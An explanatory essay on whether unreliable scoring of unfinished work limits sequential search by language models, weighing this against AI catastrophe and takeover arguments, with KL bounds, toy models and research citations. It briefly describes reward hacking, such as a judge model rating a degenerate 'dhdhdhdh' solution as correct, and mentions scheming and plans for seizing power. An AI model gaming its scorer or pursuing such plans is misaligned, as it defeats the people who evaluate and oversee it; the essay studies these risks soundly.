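# Unreliable evaluation of partial progress as a limit on sequential search

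## Sequential search and why it must score unfinished work

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's policy is its distribution over outputs before anyone adds search or selection. Sequential search repeatedly generates candidates from the policy, scores them, keeps the best and starts the next round from those. It therefore makes many selections, each affecting the later ones, whereas sampling a hundred finished answers and picking one involves a single selection.

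This matters for concerns about advanced AI because a search loop may behave quite differently from the model inside it. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the alignment researcher beren separates two kinds of system. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from past problems to good solutions and generalises from it, as most of today's machine learning does, including much of reinforcement learning. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each problem as it arises, as a chess program does by searching through moves. Beren argues that an amortised optimiser will probably stay close to its previous behaviour, while a direct optimiser can diverge from it arbitrarily, given enough compute. A language model inside a search loop is a mixture of the two, and a commenter on the post thought it quite likely that people would build direct optimisers on top of amortised ones.

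One reply to this worry is that a search of many rounds has to score unfinished work, and that such scores are unreliable. The search then stalls (further rounds bring no more true gain) or wanders (chance outweighs any true gain). The opposing view is that stronger models, real test results and better search methods will make the scores good enough.

### The search algorithms

All the methods below leave the model's weights unchanged and sample their candidates from the policy, so they depend on the policy's support, the set of outputs it can produce. Strictly, the support contains every output with a probability above zero, which for a language model excludes almost nothing. In this debate, the word usually means the outputs the policy produces with non-negligible probability.

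Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used, with scores from a learned reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is). Best-of-n needs only an outcome score, which is a score for a finished answer.

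Beam search starts with a small set of partial answers, extends each by one step in several ways, scores the results, keeps the best few, and repeats until the answers are complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version that keeps only one partial answer. It samples K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there.

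Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) came out of computer Go. It grows a tree in which each branch is, in the usual version, a different way of continuing the answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four phases:

- Selection: walk down the existing tree to a promising node.
- Expansion: ask the model for new next steps from that node.
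- Simulation: play a continuation out to estimate how well it ends.
- Backpropagation: pass the result back up to every node on the path.

During selection, the algorithm picks the step a that maximises Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward of taking step a at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that step, and c is a constant. The first term is higher for steps that have worked out well so far. The second is higher for steps that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from spending all its effort on one promising branch. Many versions skip some or all of the simulation and use a trained network's estimate instead. beren mentions this shortcut in connection with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

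Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete candidates, often computer programs. In each round, the model receives one or more of the better ones and writes a changed or combined version. A scorer ranks the new candidates, the search discards the weak ones, and the next round starts from the rest.

### Unfinished answers and finished drafts

These algorithms differ in what they score. Stepwise search, such as beam search and the usual form of MCTS, extends an unfinished answer one step at a time. Revision search, such as evolutionary search, repeatedly rewrites complete drafts or programs.

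Algorithms that share a name can be of either kind. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts MCTS systems by what a node of the tree contains. In some systems, a node is a partial reasoning trace, and moving down the tree adds a step. In others, such as LLaMA-Berry and MCTSr, every node is a complete solution, and moving down the tree rewrites it. The survey's practical guide mostly pairs mathematics with trees of partial reasoning and trained scorers, and code generation with complete, executable blocks or functions.

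Only stepwise search must score incomplete work. Half a proof has no final result to check, and half a program usually won't compile, so any score for either is a value estimate, a prediction of how well the finished work will turn out. Revision search produces a complete draft in every round, so it can apply an outcome score each time. If the draft is a program, it can also use execution feedback, a score that comes from running the program. Revision search still involves some prediction, because the best current draft may not lead to the best draft ten rounds later. An argument that scores for partial work are unreliable therefore applies most directly to stepwise search, and it needs a further premise to apply to revision search.

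Plain stepwise search and revision search also differ in which answers they are likely to reach. Plain stepwise search builds answers from continuations that the policy generates for the original prompt. In revision search, the prompt changes to include an earlier draft, so outputs that had a negligible probability at the start can become quite likely by the tenth round.

### The value of a partial answer

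Ideally, a stepwise search would score a partial answer with the value function, which is the expected score of the completed answer if the policy writes the rest. In symbols, V(x, y₁…y_h) = E[r(x, y) | y₁…y_h], where x is the prompt, y₁…y_h are the first h steps, and r is the score of the completed answer y.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) contains a toy case that can be adapted to illustrate this. A policy writes an eight-letter answer, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the answer is acceptable if it contains no c. Before the first letter, the value is (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. After four good letters it is (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, and after seven it is about 0.67. Once a c appears, the value is zero for the rest of the answer. A search with access to these values would drop a fragment at its first c instead of completing it.

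The definition ties the value to a particular policy. The same half-finished proof has a higher value if a stronger model is going to complete it. The value is also an average over continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish it from the optimal value function, which takes the best possible continuation. If only one in a hundred continuations of a fragment succeeds, the fragment has a low average value but a high optimal value, so a search guided by averages may discard it.

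The most direct way to estimate the value of a fragment is to have the policy finish it many times, score the endings and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased, but it takes a lot of compute and is noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error with sixteen continuations is 0.125, so steps worth 0.5 and 0.6 will often be ranked in the wrong order.

To avoid repeating this computation at every step, one can train a network to predict the result. Mudgal and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, every fragment of a sampled answer is labelled with that answer's final score, and the network learns the average score across possible endings. The second uses the fact that a fragment's value must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each. The network is trained to match its own predictions one token later,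 and the real score is used only at the end of the text. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the first method converges to the true value function. In practice, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, finite samples, imperfect optimisation and a network that cannot represent the true function all leave errors.

Another source is human annotators, who mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Their labels measure something slightly different from value, because a correct step can lead nowhere and a model can recover from a wrong one. A process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution, can learn from human labels or from sampled continuations, and what its scores mean depends on which it learned from. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues reports growing use of MCTS itself to produce step labels without human annotation.

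The simplest option is to prompt a language model to grade the fragment. Sometimes the model that wrote the fragment also grades it, which avoids training and maintaining a second system. Prompted judges, PRMs and other trained scorers are all learned judges, and all can misjudge a fragment in ways that only the finished answer would reveal.

### How far repeated selection can move the output

KL divergence measures how far the distribution produced by a search is from the policy. It is the average, over the search's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the search makes each output than the policy does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, suppose a procedure samples from the policy until an answer passes some threshold. If a share w of the policy's answers would pass, the divergence is exactly log(1/w), so one nat corresponds to accepting only the top 37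 percent.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n. Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when every individual output is very improbable relative to the number of samples, as with long texts and moderate n. It can also be very loose. For a policy with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases.

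The same paper extends the bound to stepwise selection. When the search picks the best of n candidates for each block of text, the bound is the single-choice bound multiplied by the expected number of blocks.

For an answer of eight steps, best-of-8 on whole answers generates 64 steps of text, and its bound is log 8 − 7/8, or 1.20 nats. Sequential search can use the same 64 steps to draw eight candidates for the first step, keep one, draw eight for the second, and so on, which raises the bound to 8 × 1.20, or 9.6 nats. In the threshold procedure, 1.20 nats is like accepting only roughly the best answer in three, and 9.6 nats is like accepting only the best in about 15,000. Best-of-n on whole answers needs n above 41,000 for its bound to reach 9.6 nats. The 1.20 and 9.6 nats are maxima, and the actual movement may be much smaller.

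The gap widens with longer answers and more candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives such bounds for a method that selects among 16-token blocks, on a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The bound is 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen. The bound for a single choice among sixteen finished answers is 1.84 nats.

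None of this shows that the output gets better, because KL divergence measures distance, not quality, and the bounds hold whatever the scorer rewards. Beirami and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a score that preferred shorter responses, and the same formula applied. How far a mistaken scorer moves the output depends on what kind of mistakes it makes, but the mathematics allows it to move the output a long way without improving it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observe that naively scaling up best-of-n can lower performance through reward hacking, where selection favours answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

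In an older result quoted in the LessWrong post *Goodheart's Law Example*, a verifier with six billion parameters made a single choice among finished sample solutions to each mathematics problem. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, while the KL bound on distance, about 5 nats at that point, keeps rising with every further sample.

### Why anyone scores partial work at all

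A search can take exponentially more computation if it waits for complete answers and uses only outcome scores, although this avoids the difficulty of scoring unfinished work.

Rohatgi and colleagues use coverage to compare the distribution one wants to sample from, the target, with the policy one has. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete answer relative to the policy. Action-level coverage is the largest such factor for any single step, given the steps before it. Drawing whole answers and accepting or rejecting them takes time proportional to sequence-level coverage. Accepting or rejecting step by step, using the true value function, takes time roughly proportional to action-level coverage multiplied by the number of steps, H. Sequence-level coverage can be at least 2^H even when action-level coverage is at most 2.

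Suppose the policy takes the right step half the time, and an answer is useful only if every step is right. With eight steps, a search over whole answers needs 256 attempts on average, or 2,048 steps of text. A search that can recognise a wrong step immediately needs about two attempts per step, or 16 steps of text. With thirty steps, the first search needs more than a billion complete answers, while the second needs about 60 steps.

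Real savings have been more modest. Mudgal and colleagues, using a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and a trained scorer, reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Their scorer was an approximation, while the exponential saving in the coverage argument is for a search that has the exact value function. Computing that function is typically intractable, so a practical stepwise search has to use estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for the simplest methods, even small errors in those estimates can grow with the length of the answer.

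## The case that noisy scores keep sequential search from going far

Inaccurate value estimates can also be a reason for optimism about AI risk. If a search cannot tell good unfinished work from bad, it may never get far enough to be dangerous. The argument has five premises:

1. Sequential search chooses between candidates before anyone knows how they will turn out, so it depends on value estimates.
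2. Value estimates are less accurate than outcome scores.
3. Each round starts from whatever the previous round kept, so the search carries its mistakes forward.
4. As the rounds go on, the true gains therefore fade, or chance swamps them.
5. Catastrophe arguments require extreme plans, far from anything the policy would ordinarily write, and only a long run of true gains could reach such plans.

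The conclusion is that sequential search will not find those plans, even though the KL bounds leave plenty of room for it to move.

The whole argument has no standard published statement, but several authors have defended something close to it. The closest is *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a LessWrong post written when OpenAI's o3 model was new. Its author separates generating thoughts from assessing them, and argues that language models have no specialised component for assessment. This matters most in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, so one wrong step can ruin the chain. The author thinks that scheming and practically any other route to catastrophe require such reasoning.

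The post's author estimates that models of that time could manage about four consecutive steps, admits that the number is made up, and guesses that human-level general AI is more than ten years away. But the author accepts that a model can partly compensate for the missing component by checking its conclusion and trying again. The argument is therefore a prediction of slow progress and doesn't establish a limit. A commenter objected that models had improved hugely at serial reasoning over the previous year, and the models discussed in the post are now several generations old.

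Other authors reach similar conclusions without relying on noisy scores. A commentary on beren's post, *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, argues that direct optimisation works in simple settings such as chess but becomes unwieldy in rich ones such as the real world, because of computational complexity that better algorithms would not remove. This argument is related to the one about noisy scores because exact value estimates would avoid much of the computation, and complexity is one reason nobody has them. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that AI systems will gain a decisive advantage through long-term planning, because they question how much extra planning ability helps in an unpredictable world. Their doubt would apply even to a planner that judged its own drafts well.

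### Why unfinished work is hard to judge

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described the gap between outcome scores and value estimates. A program can grade the final answer to a math problem by checking whether it equals the correct one, but there is no obvious automatic way to decide how much credit a partial solution deserves.

Scores are unreliable partly because a partial solution's value depends on the policy that will finish it. *ReST-RL* (2025) trains the policy before the value model because the value model learns from the solutions that policy produces. A scorer trained with one policy may misjudge how likely another is to succeed from the same partial solution.

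Some mistakes also show only later. A proof might rely on a false lemma in its third step but show no problem until the twelfth, so a scorer that reads the first five steps has to find the flaw before its effects are visible. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which the value estimate lags only one step behind the truth, yet a simple stepwise method does no better than the unguided policy.

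The opposite problem is that a fragment that looks hopeless may still lead to a correct answer, because reasoning models often abandon a failing approach and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model, explains in an appendix to its later, longer version that as outputs get longer, the model is more likely to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. This makes it even less feasible to predict the final reward from a partial response.

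Dead ends also affect the training labels. If every fragment of a correct solution is labeled good, the wrong turns in it are labeled good too. Karpathy makes the same complaint about reinforcement learning from final answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a partial remedy, DuaShepherd, which scores whether a step is correct separately from how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. It outperforms a scorer that estimates only that likelihood.

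Sampled continuations carry little information when success is rare. Suppose one fragment leads to a correct answer once in a hundred attempts and another once in a thousand. With sixteen continuations each, both will score zero about 84 percent of the time, so the scores usually don't distinguish them even though one is ten times better. Some training methods keep the uncertainty in the labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM on about 200,000 reasoning traces and uses the sampled success rate as the target, without rounding it to right or wrong. This preserves more information, but a rate near 0.5 may still mean either an even chance of success or too few samples.

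*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports an extreme case, a task called Degree-10-Path-10 on which the base model failed to sample correct solutions. Two of the training methods estimated the value of intermediate states by sampling continuations, which made each training iteration roughly five times slower. Both still had a success rate of zero after about five times as much training as the faster methods received. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, every method solved the task, and one of the two needed fewer iterations than a method that rewarded only final answers. These experiments concern training, but a search that relied on the same estimates would have no basis for choosing between intermediate states. Sampled value estimates are therefore least informative on the problems where a search most needs them, those well beyond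 the policy's ability.

Selection is a further problem because a scorer usually learns from fairly ordinary work, and the search then applies it to the most unusual work it can find. Karpathy described a training run in which a language model graded solutions and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began normally and then turned into the string "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on that string and rated it as certainly correct. He thinks optimising against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He meant steps of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, so his numbers don't carry over directly to rounds of search. The judge in his example scored whole solutions, so selection can make outcome scores unreliable as well as value estimates.

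The gap between the two is widest where a program can check the final answer. A business strategy, even when finished, is a prediction about the world and has no answer key. DeepSeek found that dependable reward models are difficult to build even for writing. This partly helps the optimist, because best-of-n has no reliable score for such plans either. But it also means that much of the difficulty of evaluating the plans in catastrophe arguments remains after they are finished, so premise 2 explains less than it seems to.

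### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

*DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025, contains an early account of a major laboratory trying PRMs and tree search and abandoning both. DeepSeek instead trained its model on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, given for example when the final answer matched the correct one or a program passed its test cases.

DeepSeek's paper reports three difficulties with process reward models (PRMs). A fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Determining whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at reranking finished responses and useful in guided search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were small compared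 with the extra computation.

DeepSeek tried tree search by prompting the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then using MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, to find answers to a set of questions. It trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process. AlphaGo had improved through a similar loop, but DeepSeek ran into two problems. The space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave the search stuck in local optima. The value model also guided every step, so the quality of the output depended directly on it, and DeepSeek found a fine-grained value model inherently difficult to train.

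The account of the value model supports premises 2 and 3 quite directly, but it is weaker evidence for the whole argument. DeepSeek gives no measurements for either attempt and warns that its failures do not show that the methods cannot work. It mainly objects to MCTS in training, where the search has to keep improving the model. It accepts that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve performance at inference, which is closer to the kind of search in this debate. The objection about reward hacking isn't specific to unfinished work, since DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for finished reasoning answers.

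The paper's main result also complicates this case, because it suggests that a model can learn to make useful judgments of partial progress from outcome scores alone. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct results and proper formatting. During training, the model began to check and revise its reasoning within a single long answer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Presumably, it had become better at judging its own unfinished work, although it had no separate scorer for partial answers. This improvement came from changing the weights, so it is not an example of search around a fixed policy.

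Later researchers have tried to avoid these problems. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) repeats DeepSeek's point about undefined steps and reports limited success in scaling PRMs to long reasoning. It instead searches over blocks of text, which need no definition of a step. *TreeRL* (2025) and *DeepSearch* (2025) both put tree search back into reinforcement learning. TreeRL values a step by the share of the finished answers below it in the tree that are correct, so it doesn't need to train a separate value model.

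DeepSeek itself suggests in the longer version of the R1 paper that MCTS could complement long reasoning, because R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of thought. On AIME 2024, R1 solves 79.8 percent of problems in a single attempt and 90.0 percent in at least one of 64 attempts. DeepSeek supports the suggestion with a majority-voting result of 86.7 percent rather than a new test of MCTS.

### How much noise it takes to stop a search

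A simple model can test whether unreliable scores lead to fading gains. In each round, the search draws eight candidates whose true gains over the current state follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It keeps the candidate with the highest score. The correlation between score and true gain is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one.

The highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42. Because the correlation ρ between score and gain is less than 1, the chosen candidate's true gain averages only 1.42ρ. The model assumes that gains add up on a scale with no maximum and that scoring errors vary randomly each time the same work is scored. Fixed errors could do more damage, because a search can select for them.

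The table shows the expected total gain, with the standard deviation across repeated searches in brackets.

| Reliability of the score | After 20 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 in every round | 25.6 (3.1) | 256 (9.9) |
| ρ = 0.1 in every round | 2.8 (4.5) | 28.5 (14.1) |
| ρ = 0.9 at first, falling by a fifth each round | 6.3 (4.3) | 6.4 (14.1) |

With ρ = 0.1, the spread is larger than the expected gain after 20 rounds, and about one search in four is worse off than when it began. But the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the spread grows only with its square root. The expected gain exceeds the spread after about 50 rounds, and after 200 only about one search in fifty is below its starting point. The poor scorer needs 180 rounds to achieve what the good one achieves in 20.

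When reliability falls by a fifth each round, the search stalls. The expected total is 1.42 × 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …), which never exceeds 6.4. Chance still changes the result each round, so a stalled search will drift randomly if it continues.

Constant noise therefore slows a search without stopping it, and the first three premises do not establish the fourth. Mistakes carry over from one round to the next, but so do gains. The argument needs another premise, which could be either that scores become less reliable as the search goes further or that steps do harm on average when nobody selects among them.

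How far the search gets depends partly on how quickly reliability falls. Suppose ρ is 0.9 divided by the round number. The expected total gain then grows without limit and passes 6.4 after about 80 rounds, but random variation grows faster than the gain, so the search wanders. If ρ falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of rounds, the expected gain eventually exceeds the random variation. Evidence that scores become somewhat less reliable with distance is therefore not enough to show that the search stops.

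Harmful steps can limit progress even when reliability is constant. If the average candidate makes things worse by 0.5, the expected gain per round is 1.42ρ − 0.5, so the work gets worse on average whenever ρ is below 0.35. More realistically, good work is harder to improve than bad work, so suppose the average candidate loses a tenth of the progress made so far. Progress then levels off where the gain from selection equals this loss, at a total gain of 14.2ρ, which is 12.8 for a scorer with ρ = 0.9 and 1.4 for one with ρ = 0.1. More candidates raise the limit, but slowly. Going from eight per round to a thousand increases the 1.42 to only 3.24. Keeping the old draft when every new one is worse would also help, provided the scorer can detect that they are worse.

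The assumption that unselected steps do harm fits revision search, since most careless changes to a good program break something. It doesn't fit stepwise search if progress is measured by the value function, because that value already averages over the policy's possible next steps, which makes an unselected step neutral on average. For stepwise search, the optimist has to show that reliability falls.

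Value estimates should generally become more accurate as an answer nears completion, because there is less left to predict. Length alone therefore won't make accuracy fall. A decline would have to come from the search moving into work unlike the scorer's training data, or from the scorer being unable to follow longer and more complicated arguments.

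## The case that better evaluation will remove the limit

A pessimist about AI risk can accept that today's searches stall and still expect later ones to go much further. The algorithms can use scores from any source. In the simple model above, the same loop gained 2.8 in 20 rounds with a poor scorer and 25.6 with a good one. On this view, current scorers cause the limit, rather than search itself, and the limit will shrink as models improve because judging unfinished work takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model that can prove a lemma is more likely to notice when the third step of a proof relies on a false one.

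A stronger policy also makes value estimates easier to obtain. In the earlier example of two fragments that rarely succeed, all sixteen continuations from each fragment failed about 84 percent of the time. If a better model succeeds twenty times as often from both fragments, all the continuations fail only about 2 percent of the time. The stronger policy also needs fewer rounds of search to reach a plan good enough to cause a catastrophe, because its first plans are better and the quality required depends on the world rather than on the policy.

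A search has to rank candidates against each other, and a stronger model's candidates may all look plausible and contain subtler mistakes. If models get better at writing candidates and at judging them at the same rate, the correlation between a candidate's score and its true gain may hardly change. Better evaluation will remove the limit only if judgment improves faster than mistakes become hard to see.

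### Sutskever's reply to the R1 difficulty

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, defended a version of this view in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as something like a value function, partly hardcoded by evolution.

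He explained the benefit with chess, where a player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach and conclude it is unpromising. With a value function, it could learn at that point not to try that approach again.

Patel raised DeepSeek's difficulty in learning the value of partial reasoning, and added that programmers often have a wrong idea, then go back and change it. Sutskever replied that this sounded like "lack of faith in deep learning". He accepted that the problem might be difficult but thought deep learning could solve it. He fully expected people to use value functions in the future, if they weren't doing so already.

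His main evidence was human learning. A teenager learning to drive can correct mistakes without an external teacher, he said, because people have a general sense of how well they are doing. He called this sense very robust, with a few exceptions around addiction. He said the human example is "a proof that it can be done", but declined to say how, because companies no longer discuss all machine learning ideas freely. One possible obstacle he mentioned is that human neurons may do more computation than people think.

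People show that a physical system can judge its own progress well, but driving is a favourable example because a learner sees within seconds that the car is drifting and has little to predict. Cases where people judge badly are closer to the problem in this debate. Sutskever himself noted that hunger guides people badly now that food is abundant. Hunger evolved under different conditions, and a search that moves far from ordinary work also takes its scorer into unfamiliar conditions. A mathematician who spends years on a proof, following a sense of which half-finished ideas are promising, would be a better example for the pessimist. But even the mathematician can prove intermediate results, and so doesn't rely on that sense alone.

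Sutskever's reply is also in tension with his main complaint about current models, that they generalise dramatically worse than people. A scorer that generalises badly will become less reliable as the search moves away from its training data. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. His confidence therefore seems to rest more on future research than on larger versions of today's models.

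### Whether a search needs a value function

Later in the interview, Sutskever said that anything one can do with a value function, one can also do without it, "just more slowly". If he is right, bad value estimates only slow progress, since a developer can always wait for finished answers and score those.

But waiting for finished answers can make search exponentially slower. In the thirty-step example above, recognising wrong steps reduced the work from more than a billion complete answers to about 60 steps. A slowdown of that size is a limit in practice. Waiting for finished answers also requires a dependable outcome score, which a business strategy doesn't have.

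Sutskever's remark was about reinforcement learning, where it is more plausible than in a search around a fixed policy, whose weights don't change. Training changes the policy, so success becomes more common and useful results come sooner. R1-Zero improved this way without a separate value function.

His forecast has partly come true. Value functions were once a standard part of reinforcement learning for language models, as *Le Critique* (2026) recounts, but many developers dropped them because they took a lot of resources to maintain and were often inaccurate. Several research groups are now trying to bring them back. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 397 billion parameters with a learned value function. They compared this with a method that gives every token of an answer the same credit, based on how the answer compares with others to the same prompt.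 The average score rose from 76.4 to 80.5 on seven benchmarks for a 35-billion-parameter model, and from 85.1 to 87.3 on five benchmarks for the largest model. Part of the 35-billion-parameter model's gain may come from also using the value function to choose training problems, which was not done for the largest model.

These results show that value estimates can help in training, but not that a search could rely on them. Training averages over many answers, so individual errors matter less. Shen and colleagues also combine the estimates with the final result, which their formula gives at least about half the weight in judging how each step turned out. A search that discards a fragment has no final result to combine with the estimate. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a standard value function's estimate rises after a step that made success less likely, according to sampled continuations,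 or falls after a step that made it more likely.

### Three routes past the limit

The most direct way to remove the limit is to build better scorers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that making scorers larger may not be enough. A network that reads a partial solution and immediately outputs a number can do only a limited amount of sequential computation, and some value functions probably need more. They therefore let the scorer reason in writing before giving a number, and found that such scorers improved more with size than those that answered immediately. They also told the scorer how large the policy was and how often it succeeded, since the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. *Le Critique* proposes giving the scorer extra information, such as a reference solution. This can help during training, when the answer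 is already known, but not in a search for a plan that nobody has found.

Execution feedback removes much of the need for prediction. If every draft is a program, the search can run each one and compare the results. A test suite can be as accurate on the two-hundredth draft as on the first if it still covers what matters, so reliability need not fall as the search goes on. This suits revision search better than stepwise search, and it requires something to run. Nobody can try a plan for seizing power a thousand times and keep the best version, though they may be able to test parts of it, such as a piece of software.

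The remaining route is to keep the unreliable scores and use a search method that tolerates them. A search can keep several candidates, return to an earlier draft, or score the same work repeatedly and take the average. In the model above, suppose the average candidate makes things worse by 0.5 and a single score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true gain. The search then loses about 0.36 per round. Averaging a hundred independent scores raises the correlation to 0.71, and the search gains about 0.51 per round. Averaging reduces only the noise that varies between scores, so an error shared by all hundred remains.

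### Planning from constraints

The case for a limit also assumes that search means generating candidates and discarding the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) calls this "babble and prune" and argues that capable planners mostly work differently. For example, someone with a nearly full calendar who is planning a grocery trip first looks for a free slot. Then they choose a shop near wherever they will be, and perhaps move the trip to the end of the day so that the frozen food can go straight home. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so the planner doesn't have to imagine and rank dozens of complete trips, and can leave the details until later.

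Problem relaxation is a general way to find such shortcuts. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, the planner can ignore the walls, which makes the shortest path to the exit a straight line. The length of that line helps it decide which corridors to explore first.

The maze also shows that a search can succeed with inaccurate estimates. The straight-line distance is usually too short, sometimes by a lot, but never too long. A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, still always finds the shortest route with this estimate, because it never rejects a route for looking longer than it is. A less accurate estimate makes the search explore more corridors but doesn't make the answer worse. Errors that all run in one direction can therefore be harmless, but nobody has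 a comparable guarantee about the direction of errors for plans written in ordinary language.

Leon Lang, commenting on the post, objected that finding something that satisfies a constraint usually involves generating options. For example, a program that lists open shops has to go through a database. johnswentworth replied that generating options works badly when solutions fill a tiny fraction of the space, but is fine for a small subproblem. Most of the work goes into dividing the large problem into small ones. Suppose a plan has six independent parts with ten options each. There are a million complete plans, but only sixty options to check.

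This weakens the first premise of the case for a limit, because a planner can often check whether an unfinished plan violates a constraint without predicting how the plan will end. The planner still has to judge some unfinished work by guessing which constraints matter most and whether the parts are independent. A bad division may become apparent only when the parts fail to fit together. Lang similarly said that relaxing a problem already requires some sense of how problems are structured.

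### Why developers would pay for better evaluation

An agent can't manage a long task if it follows its first idea to the end however badly it goes, or if it reconsiders everything after each step and so makes little progress on any approach. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, study the ability to avoid both extremes, which they call stepping back. Ideally, an agent drops its current approach as soon as a fresh look at its priorities would put something else first. It wastes time if it looks before that point, because the review changes nothing, or after it, because it has continued work that an earlier review would have ended.

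Following this rule requires estimating the value of the current approach, meaning how it will turn out compared with the alternatives. Any company that sells agents for long tasks therefore has a reason to improve these estimates, even if it has no interest in search.

Commercial pressure might also not improve evaluation as much as the pessimist's argument requires. People readily give up a proof technique that isn't working, but they can spend years on a degree or project that no longer serves their goals, and employers pay them anyway. One explanation is that small attempts fail often enough to give people practice, while large plans fail rarely. An agent with the same weakness could still be very profitable.

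Joe Carlsmith makes a broader economic argument in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He worries that humans may be unable to tell whether an AI's alignment research is any good. But he takes some comfort because the same problem affects research on making AI more capable, as well as product design, business strategy and the search for cancer treatments. It should slow that work too, so companies will probably put a lot of effort into solving it. His argument is a reason to doubt that poor evaluation will keep limiting what AI systems can do.

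He then gives three reasons for caution. Evaluation errors may matter less in other fields, so a solution that is good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. Solutions may also arrive too late, when AI systems are already improving rapidly. And some alignment research is harder to evaluate than most science. Work is easiest to evaluate when its goal is to raise a measurable number. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but experiments and formal methods have given it a good record. Conceptual work, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, relies almost entirely on thought and argument, and its disputes can persist indefinitely.

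The last of these limits also applies to the pessimist's argument. A long-range plan to take control of a society is more like political strategy than programming. Carlsmith notes that even in business, where the eventual profit is measurable, training on such distant results is slow and there are few examples to learn from. Incentives may therefore produce excellent scorers for code well before they produce good ones for long-range political plans. However, he expects automated empirical research to help by testing many ways of evaluating conceptual work, and he notes that AI systems were already decent at philosophy.

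### Reliability has to keep pace with distance

Establishing the pessimist's case would take more than better average accuracy. Suppose again that a scorer starts with a correlation of 0.9 and loses a fifth of it each round, which limits the total gain to 6.4. Raising the initial correlation to 1 increases the limit only to 7.1, while keeping it at 0.9 and slowing the loss to a twentieth per round increases the limit to 25.6. If the correlation instead stays at 0.3 in every round, the total gain passes 7.1 after 17 rounds and keeps growing.

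Tests on ordinary partial solutions mostly measure the first score. The pessimist needs evidence about how quickly the connection between scores and true quality weakens as a search moves away from the policy, and whether it weakens more slowly when the model is stronger. Some weakening is compatible with the pessimist's view, as long as it is slower than the square-root rate given above and unselected steps do no harm on average.

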